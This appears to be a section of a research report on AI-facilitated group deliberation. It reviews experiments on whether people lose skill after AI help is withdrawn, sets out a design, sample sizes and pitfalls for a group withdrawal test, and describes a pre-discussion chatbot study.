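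### Who decides how the facilitator behaves

Researchers automated facilitation before they had chatbots like these. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a video platform that can run Deliberative Polls without a human moderator. The platform manages the agenda and the speaker queue, nudges participants, and relies on them for some of the moderation. Its developers at Stanford University hoped that hundreds of thousands of groups could eventually deliberate at once, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Training enough human moderators for that would have been too hard.

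Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated these discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones on questions such as whether the discussion had been valuable and whether people had considered opposing arguments. But the researchers compared an automated online event in Japan with an earlier in-person event on a very similar topic, so the moderator wasn't the only difference.

High ratings also don't answer the objection in Alnemr (2020), *Emancipation cannot be programmed*, that experts design algorithmic facilitators without involving citizens, who then can't properly scrutinise them. A discussion may therefore meet high standards of deliberation even though experts designed it undemocratically. The charity experiment gives this objection some support, because participants had no practical way to discover that the facilitator had affected where their money went.

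Supporters of automation can reply that the alternative is often no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues make this point about five-minute meetings, for which hardly anyone would hire a professional. That is a good reason to automate some facilitation, but it doesn't settle who should write the instructions. Liu and colleagues offer a more direct answer. Their program uses a plain-language rulebook and cites the rules behind each decision, so people can inspect how it works. Alnemr also wants people to have a say in the design. A committee of twelve could do this fairly easily, because the instructions can fit on a page. Members who wrote them together would also have to discuss what good facilitation involves.

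### Groups that had just lost the facilitator

None of these studies brought groups back later to hold a discussion without the AI, so researchers can't tell from the extra facts, correct hires or reduced friction how the same groups would manage their next meeting alone.

The larger charity experiment comes closest to a withdrawal test, because Parisi and colleagues randomised the order of the rounds. Some groups had their round without AI first, while others had it after one or two rounds with a facilitator. The published averages allow a rough comparison:

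| When the group had its round without AI | Earlier rounds with AI | Average rise in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 25.1 points |
| Second | 1 | 28.8 points |
| Third | 2 | 32.9 points |

Groups that had just lost the facilitator showed no sign of a drop. Agreement rose by 7.8 points more in groups that had already done two rounds with AI than in groups that had done none. The rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points worse to 18 points better, so a large immediate drop is unlikely.

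This doesn't show that the facilitator taught the groups anything, because by the third round they had also spent ten minutes practising together. No group did all three rounds without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from any lasting effect of the facilitator. If practice alone would have added 15 points, for instance, the earlier AI help would have lowered agreement by about 7 points. Even with such a comparison group, the researchers would have measured agreement after only five or ten minutes of AI help, whereas the housing committee might use its facilitator every month for years.

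## What happens to people's performance when AI help is taken away

The charity groups that had just lost their AI facilitator showed no drop in agreement, but they had used it for ten minutes at most, and there was no comparison group that never had it. Experiments on individuals do include that comparison. Researchers give some people an AI assistant, take it away, and then give everyone the same test. People who used the assistant to get answers often do worse on the test than people who never had it, while those who used it for hints or kept explaining their own thinking mostly do about as well. Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on groups with an AI mediator, so any conclusion about groups has to be inferred from the results for individuals.

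### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 adults in the United States. DemocracyNext cites these experiments.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

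The second experiment repeated the first with more people and better controls. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with five before the assistant was removed and three after. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
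|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The harm is probably smaller than the first row shows. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that vanished, in case the sudden change was distracting. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is about a fifth of a problem out of three.

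People who had used AI gave up on more problems in all three experiments, but in the second and largest the difference could easily be due to chance. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so in the other two experiments giving up could account for as much as half of the gap in problems solved. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be a reduced willingness to keep trying.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower and harder than before, and that people who get answers immediately miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. The experiments didn't test either explanation. They lasted about 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade within hours or build up in people who use AI every day. Participants also had little reason to persist because their pay didn't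 depend on their answers, whereas a committee facing an urgent problem has to reach a decision.

### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group had solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications had solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. The harm therefore seems to fall on people who asked for answers.

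That comparison wasn't randomised, because people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89%. They had practised in much the same way as the comparison group, so their better score probably means they were more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems. The people who asked the AI for hints may also have differed from the others in ability or motivation.

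A school experiment in Turkey offers better evidence, because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high-school students an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 to use while practising mathematics. Others got a tutoring version. It drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. A comparison group had only its usual materials. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares such studies, gives the number of students as 839.

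Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than the comparison group, but their grades were 17% lower on an exam taken without it. That gap of 0.19 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Students with the tutoring version scored almost the same as the comparison group (0.01 standard deviations lower), so the safeguards prevented nearly all of the harm but didn't help students learn more than those who had no AI. Because the tutor combined hints with teachers' input, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

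*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar pattern among participants who got feedback designed to make them think about when to rely on an AI assistant. They asked it for fewer answers, and on a later test without it they did about as well as people who had never had AI. For the housing committee, this suggests that a facilitator that asks "What do you two still disagree about?" is safer than one that supplies the summary, but not that the question alone will make anyone better at summarising than an ordinary meeting would.

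### Studies that found no loss

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied beginners playing the end of a game of Othello, in which the player with more discs on the board at the end wins. One group of 111 people played a position with an AI coach that knew the best move and would reveal it if asked. Another 100 people played the same position without the coach. Everyone then played two similar positions without help.

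While the coach was available, players who had it finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those playing alone. After it was taken away, the players who had used it finished only 0.25 discs ahead on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 behind to 1.09 ahead.

By a rough calculation, that interval includes losses of up to about 0.19 standard deviations, the same size as the Turkish students' loss, so the two results don't contradict each other. The players had also passed a test of how well they could write instructions for an AI, and those with the coach had to send it at least five messages. Less careful users might have fared worse.

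Players who often explained their thinking later played better without the coach, while those who often asked for the next move played worse. One participant asked the coach "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and won with 33 discs, but averaged 24 without it. Another asked about general principles, lost badly with the coach and called it unhelpful, then tied for the best unassisted score in the study. These are correlations, and people who think aloud may pay more attention to the board. Coached players also rated their unassisted play as more successful than uncoached players rated theirs, although they played hardly any better.

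Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also found no loss. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, with or without an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem unaided. People who had used AI did no worse, and those with less education did slightly better. But the questions didn't test whether people could handle a new problem unaided. The housing committee, similarly, might be able to explain a statement that AI drafted in March but still struggle to write a new one without AI in April.

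People can also improve while using AI, but less than they would have without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available to some of them, then alone again. Those without AI sped up by 1.95 correct answers a minute, compared with 1.32 for those who could get AI help cheaply. The statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

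### A month of checking the news

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

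The chatbot corrected many mistaken beliefs, raising accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items under discussion, but it didn't make people better at judging news without it. Before they used the chatbot in the last session, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Right after they used it, their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of that decline came from failing to spot fakes.

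The study gives reasonable evidence that a month of these conversations built no lasting skill, but much weaker evidence that they damaged the skill people already had. It had no comparison group without AI, so participants may just have become bored or tired, and it used only 49 news items. Accuracy also seemed to recover between sessions, which fits fatigue or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot better than a permanent loss.

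Participants' sense of what they had learned was a poor guide to their unaided performance. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of them as having begun sceptical and come to believe that the AI was teaching them, but the unaided accuracy of participants as a group hadn't improved.

### Doctors who use AI every day

The colonoscopy research is valuable because it covers experienced professionals over months of real work. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the study that prompted concern about unassisted performance. Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths, then used it in only some procedures. In unassisted procedures, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

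The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Zhou points out that the study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas found per procedure also fell, but that change could be due to chance.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they had it and after its removal. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

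| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the loss may fade once people stop using the tool. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If that is right, a committee that uses an AI summariser at most meetings could do badly at the occasional meeting without it, yet recover after giving it up entirely. But the Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors' last period came about 17 months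 after their first, and they might have improved more in that time if they had never used the software.

### From one person to a committee

No published study appears to have given groups an AI mediator, taken it away, and compared them with groups that never had one. The nearest group evidence comes from the charity rounds run by Parisi and colleagues and from a study of self-reflection by Li and colleagues. In the self-reflection study, a chatbot prepared people individually but took no part in their discussion, so the study doesn't show what happens when a mediator is removed.

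Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that relying too heavily on AI could erode the capacities deliberation is supposed to build. They recommend making AI help optional and having people check whatever it writes. These precautions are sensible, but the argument isn't based on evidence from groups that had AI help taken away.

Results from people tested alone could overstate or understate the effect on a group. They could overstate it because someone solving fractions alone has nobody to turn to when the AI is taken away, whereas in a group, if one member has become rusty at summarising, another may step in. They could understate it when a committee depends on one person for a skill. If the only member who could summarise a quarrel lost that ability, the average member's ability would barely change, but the meetings could become much worse.

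### How a group could lose capacity

The simplest way AI mediation could weaken people's skills is by substitution. The AI does work that members would otherwise do, so they get less practice at summarising and at answering an angry neighbour. The fraction and mathematics experiments support this explanation best, because people did worse at the kind of task the AI had been doing for them once it was taken away. None of the experiments involved conflict, so it is a guess whether the same holds for handling it.

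Members may also come to expect AI help whenever they get stuck. Suppose Amina and Joan reach an impasse over the lift. Without AI, there is an awkward silence until somebody can't stand it any longer and suggests a way forward. A live AI facilitator could step in before a hesitant member decided to speak. If the facilitator were taken away after a year of this, people might sit through the silence waiting for help. The higher skip rates in two of Liu and colleagues' experiments may reflect something similar in individuals. The effect could be worse in a group, where each member can also wait for the others.

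The slowest loss comes from changes in membership. If three of the twelve members leave each year, the whole committee could turn over in four years. By then it might have no members who have seen a person summarise a quarrel or bring a discussion back to the point. The committee would have lost a role that new members used to learn by watching Luis, even though no individual had lost any skill. Experiments that follow the same people from start to finish can't detect this kind of loss.

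A committee might not notice any of these changes. The Othello players who had used a coach felt more successful afterwards but did not play reliably better, and a committee accustomed to smooth meetings could be just as confident.

### How a group could keep its capacity or gain some

A live AI facilitator takes over much less of the work than an assistant that solves a whole fraction problem. If it posts a summary every ten minutes, members still spend the time in between giving reasons and answering each other, and they may have more time for this if they repeat themselves less. This is a strong objection to comparing the two when the facilitator mainly asks questions, but a weak one when the tool drafts a statement from private opinions.

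A facilitator can also set an example. Members who see a fair summary of both sides every month may start to produce their own, much as new members once learned from Luis. But Rani and colleagues found that after a chatbot had spent a month showing people how to check sources and look for faults in images, they were no better at judging news alone. A good example probably helps more if members have to try the skill themselves soon afterwards.

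People who rarely deliberate have little practice to lose. A tool that translates, or draws in people who would otherwise have stayed silent, could even give them practice they would never have had. This argument applies less to the housing committee, which meets every month and so has more practice to lose.

### How far to believe the claim of lost capacity

There is fairly good evidence that people who let AI do a task for them perform somewhat worse at it immediately after losing the AI. Randomised experiments in mathematics and reading support this, though the best-controlled ones found small effects. The evidence that this effect lasts for weeks or months is weak and contradictory.

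It is plausible that using an AI mediator reduces a group's ability to deliberate without one, but nobody has tested this. A loss is most plausible with tools that supply finished text, and for skills that members would otherwise have practised regularly, and least plausible with facilitators that ask questions and leave members to answer them. The size of any loss is unknown, and if a committee reported no loss after using an AI summariser for a year, that would be consistent with the evidence so far.

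## Running a withdrawal test on groups

A withdrawal test on groups needs no new methods. Researchers would score how well groups deliberate without help, randomly give some of them an AI mediator for several sessions, then remove it and score all the groups again. But to detect a modest effect, they would need hundreds of groups whose members all keep coming back, which is probably the main reason nobody seems to have run such a test.

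### The procedure

1. Hold a baseline session. Every group discusses a contested question without help, and researchers score it on the measures they will use at the end.
2. Randomly assign whole groups to an AI mediator, a human facilitator, no help, or an AI mediator with fading help.
3. Run at least three sessions under these conditions. The groups without help meet just as often, for just as long and on the same topics, so that they get a fair amount of practice.
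4. Take away all the help and hold a session on a new topic.
5. Some weeks later, hold another unassisted session on another new topic.

If the final topic is harder than the baseline topic, a group's worse performance could be mistaken for a loss of skill. Half the groups in each condition should therefore discuss one topic at baseline and another in step 4, and the other half should discuss them in the reverse order. The people who score the transcripts shouldn't know which help a group had.

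Higher scores with AI can go with lower ability without it, so the test continues past step 3 even though stopping there would cost less. Li and colleagues found that Othello players who did better with an AI coach tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Cruces and colleagues tested people without AI, but immediately and on the same business problem, so they describe their result as "carry over" and avoid calling it learning. The new topic and the later repeat address those two limitations.

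| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| AI mediator and no help, in step 4 | Whether having had the tool changed unassisted ability |
| Human facilitator and no help, in step 4 | Whether having any facilitator changed it |
| AI mediator and human facilitator, in step 4 | Whether the kind of facilitator matters |
| Fading help and full AI mediation, in step 4 | Whether reducing the help leaves groups more able |
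| No help, at baseline and in step 4 | How much groups change over the same months anyway |
| AI mediator, at baseline and in step 4 | Whether these groups got worse, or only improved less than the others |
| The gaps in step 4 and in step 5 | Whether the effect lasts |

Including groups led by human facilitators makes the result easier to interpret. If groups do equally badly after losing a human facilitator or an AI mediator, the trouble probably comes from being helped at all, so switching to a human chair wouldn't fix it. This condition needs many facilitators, though, because an unusually good one could raise the scores of every group they lead. Researchers who can run only two conditions should keep the one with the AI mediator and the one with no help.

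### How many groups it takes

The number of groups needed in each condition is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*² × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *d* is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, measured in standard deviations of the groups' scores, and *ρ* is the correlation between a group's baseline score and its final one. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists.

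In their self-reflection experiment, Li and colleagues found a difference of *d* = 0.31, which meant that 62% of the groups that had talked to the chatbot scored above the median group that hadn't. Detecting an effect of about this size (*d* = 0.30) without a baseline requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.09, or about 175 groups per condition. A baseline that correlates 0.6 with the outcome reduces this to 112 (175 × (1 − 0.36)), because it accounts for some of the differences that existed between groups before anyone had any help.

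A correlation of 0.6 is a somewhat optimistic assumption. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values when the two measurements were further apart in time. Those measurements were patients' reports of their own health, and scores for two discussions on different topics might well be less correlated.

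| Correlation with baseline | Groups per condition |
|---|---|
| No baseline | 175 |
| 0.3 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 131 |
| 0.6 | 112 |

These figures assume that researchers adjust for the baseline statistically. Subtracting the baseline from the final score is simpler but requires more groups. With subtraction, researchers would need 140 groups per condition at a correlation of 0.6 and 245 at 0.3. The second figure is higher than the number they would need with no baseline.

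Each group counts as one observation, whatever its size, because its members respond to each other. Scoring 112 groups of three as 336 independent people would make the result look far more certain than it is. Parisi and colleagues also treated the group as the unit of analysis in the charity experiments, and divided the 5% significance level by the number of planned comparisons. Doing the same for three comparisons with the unassisted groups would raise the required number of groups from 112 to 149.

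Even that may not be enough. The best-controlled experiments on individuals found losses of about 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small takes 252 groups per condition, with the baseline and a single comparison. (The match is rough, since groups' scores may spread out more or less than individuals' do.)

### What dropout does to the numbers

Suppose groups have three members and meet four times after the baseline, three times with help and once without. If each person has a 2% chance of dropping out at each session, the probability that all three members stay for all four sessions is 0.98¹², or 0.785. To finish with 112 intact groups per condition, researchers must start with 112 / 0.785 = 143.

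| Dropout per person per session | Groups still intact | Groups to start with, per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 143 |
| 5% | 54% | 208 |
| 10% | 28% | 397 |

Keeping 112 groups for the delayed repeat as well would take 152 groups at 2% dropout and 544 at 10%.

With four conditions, even 2% dropout would mean recruiting 1,716 people. At the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, five one-hour sessions would cost up to $129,000, and human facilitators would have to lead more than 400 meetings. At 10% dropout, the study would have to start with 4,764 people. Single-session studies avoid most of this, but they still lose people. Parisi and colleagues lost 15% of their recruits in the larger experiment, and Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people for half an hour and ended up with 1,173 in complete groups. Some of the people lost never reached a discussion, but a study over several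 months would also need the same three people to be free at the same time for every session.

Adding a spare member to each group greatly reduces the number of people needed. If researchers form groups of four and keep any group that still has three, then at 10% dropout they need 196 groups per condition, or 784 people, compared with 1,191 people for groups of three. Losing a member changes a group somewhat, so researchers should check that this happened equally often in every condition.

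### Separating personal skill from group habit

If the groups that had the AI mediator do worse in step 4, the members may have lost skills, or the groups may never have developed good habits together. Researchers can find out which by reshuffling people into new groups and holding one more unassisted session.

Three groups of three from the same condition make a convenient block. Their nine members form three new groups, each with one person from each old group, so nobody is placed with a former groupmate. The new groups all draw their members from the same old groups, so the analysis has to treat the block as a unit.

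Here are invented scores:

| | Original groups | Reshuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Never had help | 60 | 52 |
| Had the AI mediator | 50 | 48 |
| Gap | 10 | 4 |

About four points of the gap remained after people moved to new groups, and the other six were specific to the original groups. Both rows fall, which is normal. *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* reports that research in several fields commonly finds that groups perform worse when their members change. Researchers who reshuffled only the AI groups would mistake that drop for an effect of the tool.

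How much a group loses depends on the sort of habit it had. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, distinguish routines from a group's knowledge of who knows what. That knowledge depends on particular people and weakens when they leave, whereas anyone can carry out the steps of a routine. Members of the housing committee who know that Joan understands the roof can't use that on a different committee. They could still ask for unanswered objections before a vote, especially if everyone in the new group already has that habit.

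Reshuffling people into new groups can mistake a shared habit for personal skill. Three strangers who have all spent months with an AI facilitator may all wait for it to summarise. Mixing people from different conditions avoids this problem. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual skills. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted, and they scored higher on social intelligence but not on IQ. A withdrawal test could use the same method to measure whether former AI users raise or lower the performance of the groups they join, though each extra session would increase dropout.

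Replacing one member at a time is closer to how real committees change. *Adaptive Team Performance* describes an experiment with 60 student teams in which some teams lost a member and got an experienced replacement from another team, while others of the same size stayed intact. The same comparison in a withdrawal test would show whether a group can still run a meeting after a member like Luis has moved away.

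### Why groups shouldn't take turns

In a crossover design, every group tries both conditions, half of the groups in one order and half in the other. Each group serves as its own comparison, so the study needs half as many participants or fewer, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. Given the numbers above, this reduction makes the design very attractive.

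But a crossover works only when a treatment's effect disappears soon after the treatment stops. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* warns against using crossovers to test training for health workers, who cannot be "untrained" before the comparison period begins. The problem is worse for a withdrawal test, because the lasting effect is what researchers want to measure.

Suppose groups score 50 without help and 60 with an AI mediator, and using the mediator lowers their later unassisted score by 5 points.

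| Order | First period | Second period | Apparent benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then no help | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| No help, then AI | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The average apparent benefit is 12.5 points, although the true benefit is 10, because the damage the tool did to the groups made it look more useful. Conversely, a mediator that taught groups something lasting would look less useful than it was. A break between the periods doesn't solve this, because a break long enough for the effect to fade would remove what the test is meant to measure.

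Researchers can still offer the AI mediator to the other groups after the final session, which gives people assigned to "no help" a reason to stay in the study.

### What goes wrong, and how it shows

People who rely on a tool may leave a study that takes it away. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on software developers' tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to how much AI now speeds developers up, though it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

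In a withdrawal test, the groups most dependent on the mediator might quit just before step 4, and the groups that stayed would make the tool look harmless. A jump in dropout in one condition when the help ends is a warning sign. Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but strong groups may still be leaving one condition and weak groups another, so researchers should also compare the baseline scores of the groups that left. Liu and colleagues had this kind of problem in their first fraction experiment and fixed it with a pretest. Telling participants before they join that the last sessions will be unassisted also helps, as does holding back part of the payment until then.

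Members may also secretly use AI in the unassisted session, though this seems to be rare in paid online research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their roughly 713,000 submissions on Prolific, a recruitment site. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. At that rate, about 3% of three-person groups would include someone using it, but the share would rise to 27% if the rate were 10%.

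Differences in chatbot use between conditions matter more here than the overall rate. Sehgal and colleagues found that heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to use it on a study, and months with an AI mediator could encourage the same habit. If groups that lost the mediator secretly replace it with a chatbot, the chatbot will hide any loss of skill. A ban may not deter them, since researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which people were known to have broken one.

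Typing records can expose some hidden AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs during a survey of 250 people. They suspected AI in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the choice of recruitment site matters a lot. They could not confirm which answers AI had written. In a group chat, the suspicious pattern would be a long, polished message that arrives all at once after its sender has left the window. Holding the final session in person, with phones collected beforehand, is more reliable.

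An easy task can completely hide a loss in groups' ability to deliberate. If 95% of groups solve a hidden-profile task at baseline, they could get noticeably worse and still solve it. A very hard task can also hide a loss, because groups that are already guessing can't score much lower. In a pilot, scores should spread across the middle of the scale if the task is neither too easy nor too hard.

Surprise is harder to distinguish from lost skill. A group that expects a summary and doesn't get one may spend ten minutes working out what to do, even if its members can summarise well. Researchers can give the groups that had no AI help an on-screen agenda and remove it at the same point, as Liu and colleagues did with a sidebar. A group study should also announce the removal in advance and check the delayed repeat. If a gap appears in step 4 but is gone by step 5, the cause was probably surprise,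 or a lost skill that came back quickly with use. Either would mean one bad meeting for the housing committee after the subscription lapsed.

### When "no difference" means no harm

If a study finds no statistically significant difference between groups that had the AI mediator and groups that didn't, the tool may be harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They then test whether they can rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

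In the following invented studies, the groups that had the tool always score 0.05 standard deviations worse, and the baseline correlates 0.6 with the outcome. None of the differences is significant.

| Groups per condition | 90% interval | Margin of 0.30 | Margin of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.47 to +0.37 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 112 | −0.23 to +0.13 | Negligible | Unresolved |
| 275 | −0.16 to +0.06 | Negligible | Negligible |

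The smallest study is compatible with a serious loss, so it would be wrong to report it as showing no harm. The middle study's conclusion depends entirely on the margin, so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases it on the smallest effect anyone would care about. The housing committee could ask how much worse its unassisted meetings would have to get before it cancelled the summariser. If groups' average DQI scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, a margin of 0.20 is 0.4 points, or one point lost on two of every five messages.

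A margin of 0.30 seems too generous, because it would treat as negligible a loss 50% larger than the one Turkish students showed in their mathematics exam. A margin of 0.20 is easier to defend, but confirming equivalence within it with 80% power takes about 275 groups per condition, even if the true difference is zero. Researchers who care only about harm can run just the test for a loss, which takes 198 groups per condition.

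### A cheap check for one committee

The housing committee can't recruit hundreds of groups, but it can regularly meet without its AI summariser. It would hold three meetings before introducing the summariser, then leave it off at every third meeting for a year. It should fix the dates in advance, or it will end up going without the summariser only when the agenda is easy.

Somebody records these seven unassisted meetings and removes names, dates and any mention of the tool from the transcripts. Two people from outside the building then score the transcripts in random order, without knowing which meeting came first. They could apply the DQI and count the messages that keep the discussion on track.

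Suppose the total DQI scores are 7.1, 6.8 and 7.4 before the group starts using the summariser, and 6.6, 6.2, 6.4 and 5.9 afterwards. Every later meeting scored lower than every earlier one. Only one of the 35 ways to choose three meetings out of seven picks out the three highest scores, so chance alone would produce this pattern about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to use the summariser less and see whether the scores recover.

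The check can't prove that the summariser caused the decline, because the later topics may have been nastier or two good members may have left. It also can't detect whether the group would have improved without the summariser, because there is no comparison group. Nor are steady scores from so few meetings evidence that the summariser did no harm. Medical researchers who alternate treatments in a single patient face a similar limit. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that carry-over shows only after a switch, so researchers can learn little about it from one patient with few switches.

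The check also changes what it measures, because the four meetings a year without the summariser let the committee practise deliberating unaided. A committee that passes learns something about the effects of using the tool at two-thirds of its meetings, but much less about using it at every meeting.

Forty cooperatives could run a small withdrawal test with a comparison group if they all ran the same check and drew lots to decide which twenty got a summariser. The test could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

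## Using AI to prepare people before they talk to each other

Members of a group can also talk to a chatbot, or practise a skill with one, before a meeting and then deliberate with each other without AI. This avoids much of the substitution that critics see in the Habermas Machine, because people still have to answer one another and keep the discussion on track. In one large experiment, a few minutes with a chatbot that asked questions improved the discussion that followed, and in another, coaching improved the way people responded to someone in distress. Neither experiment measured whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

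### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Li and colleagues ran their self-reflection experiment with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one proposal: to end federal funding for public broadcasters, to make people work, study or volunteer in order to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or to let local police use live facial recognition in public. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions at the start. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated how far they agreed with the proposal, then spent seven minutes on one of these activities:

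- a private chat with an AI chatbot about their own view (128 groups)
- writing about their view alone, in answer to set questions (132 groups)
- an unrelated video (131 groups).

Afterwards, people discussed the proposal for ten minutes by text chat, without AI, in groups whose members had all done the same activity.

The chatbot and the written questions had the same aims. Both asked people what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how somebody who disagreed might reason. The chatbot was instructed to keep replies to two or three sentences, to avoid praise, and not to argue for a side or try to make anyone less extreme. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested looking it up. In the last two minutes it was supposed to sum up the person's view, so that they had a clear summary to take into the discussion.

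The table shows the differences in the groups' DQI scores, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | All groups | Divided groups (303) | Like-minded groups (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot against written questions | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written questions against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Across all groups, the chatbot's advantage over each alternative is unlikely to be due to chance, while the written questions made no detectable difference. The advantage over the video was 0.23 points per message, or about one extra point every four messages. The largest apparent gains were in justification, compromise and respect for counterarguments, but the chatbot groups did not differ reliably from the video groups in any of the seven categories, so it is hard to tell which part of the discussion improved.

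Preparation could plausibly help most where people disagree, since the chatbot had asked them to think about the other side, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the like-minded groups discussed broadcasting, so the topic could explain their result, and by a rough calculation the difference between divided and like-minded groups could be due to chance. Like-minded groups' opinions also became more extreme during the discussion whichever activity they had done beforehand, whereas human facilitators in the Finnish experiment had restrained that shift a little.

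### What changed in people's own accounts

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons about 0.17 standard deviations higher than people in the other two conditions did. After the discussion, their answers to the same set of attitude questions no longer differed reliably from the video group's. Li and colleagues suggest that talking to real opponents gave everyone else what the chatbot had given its users beforehand.

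The changes in opinion fit this explanation. During the seven minutes, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the proposal, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, ratings had changed by about the same amount on average in all three conditions. The chatbot seems to have made some of this change happen earlier without increasing the total.

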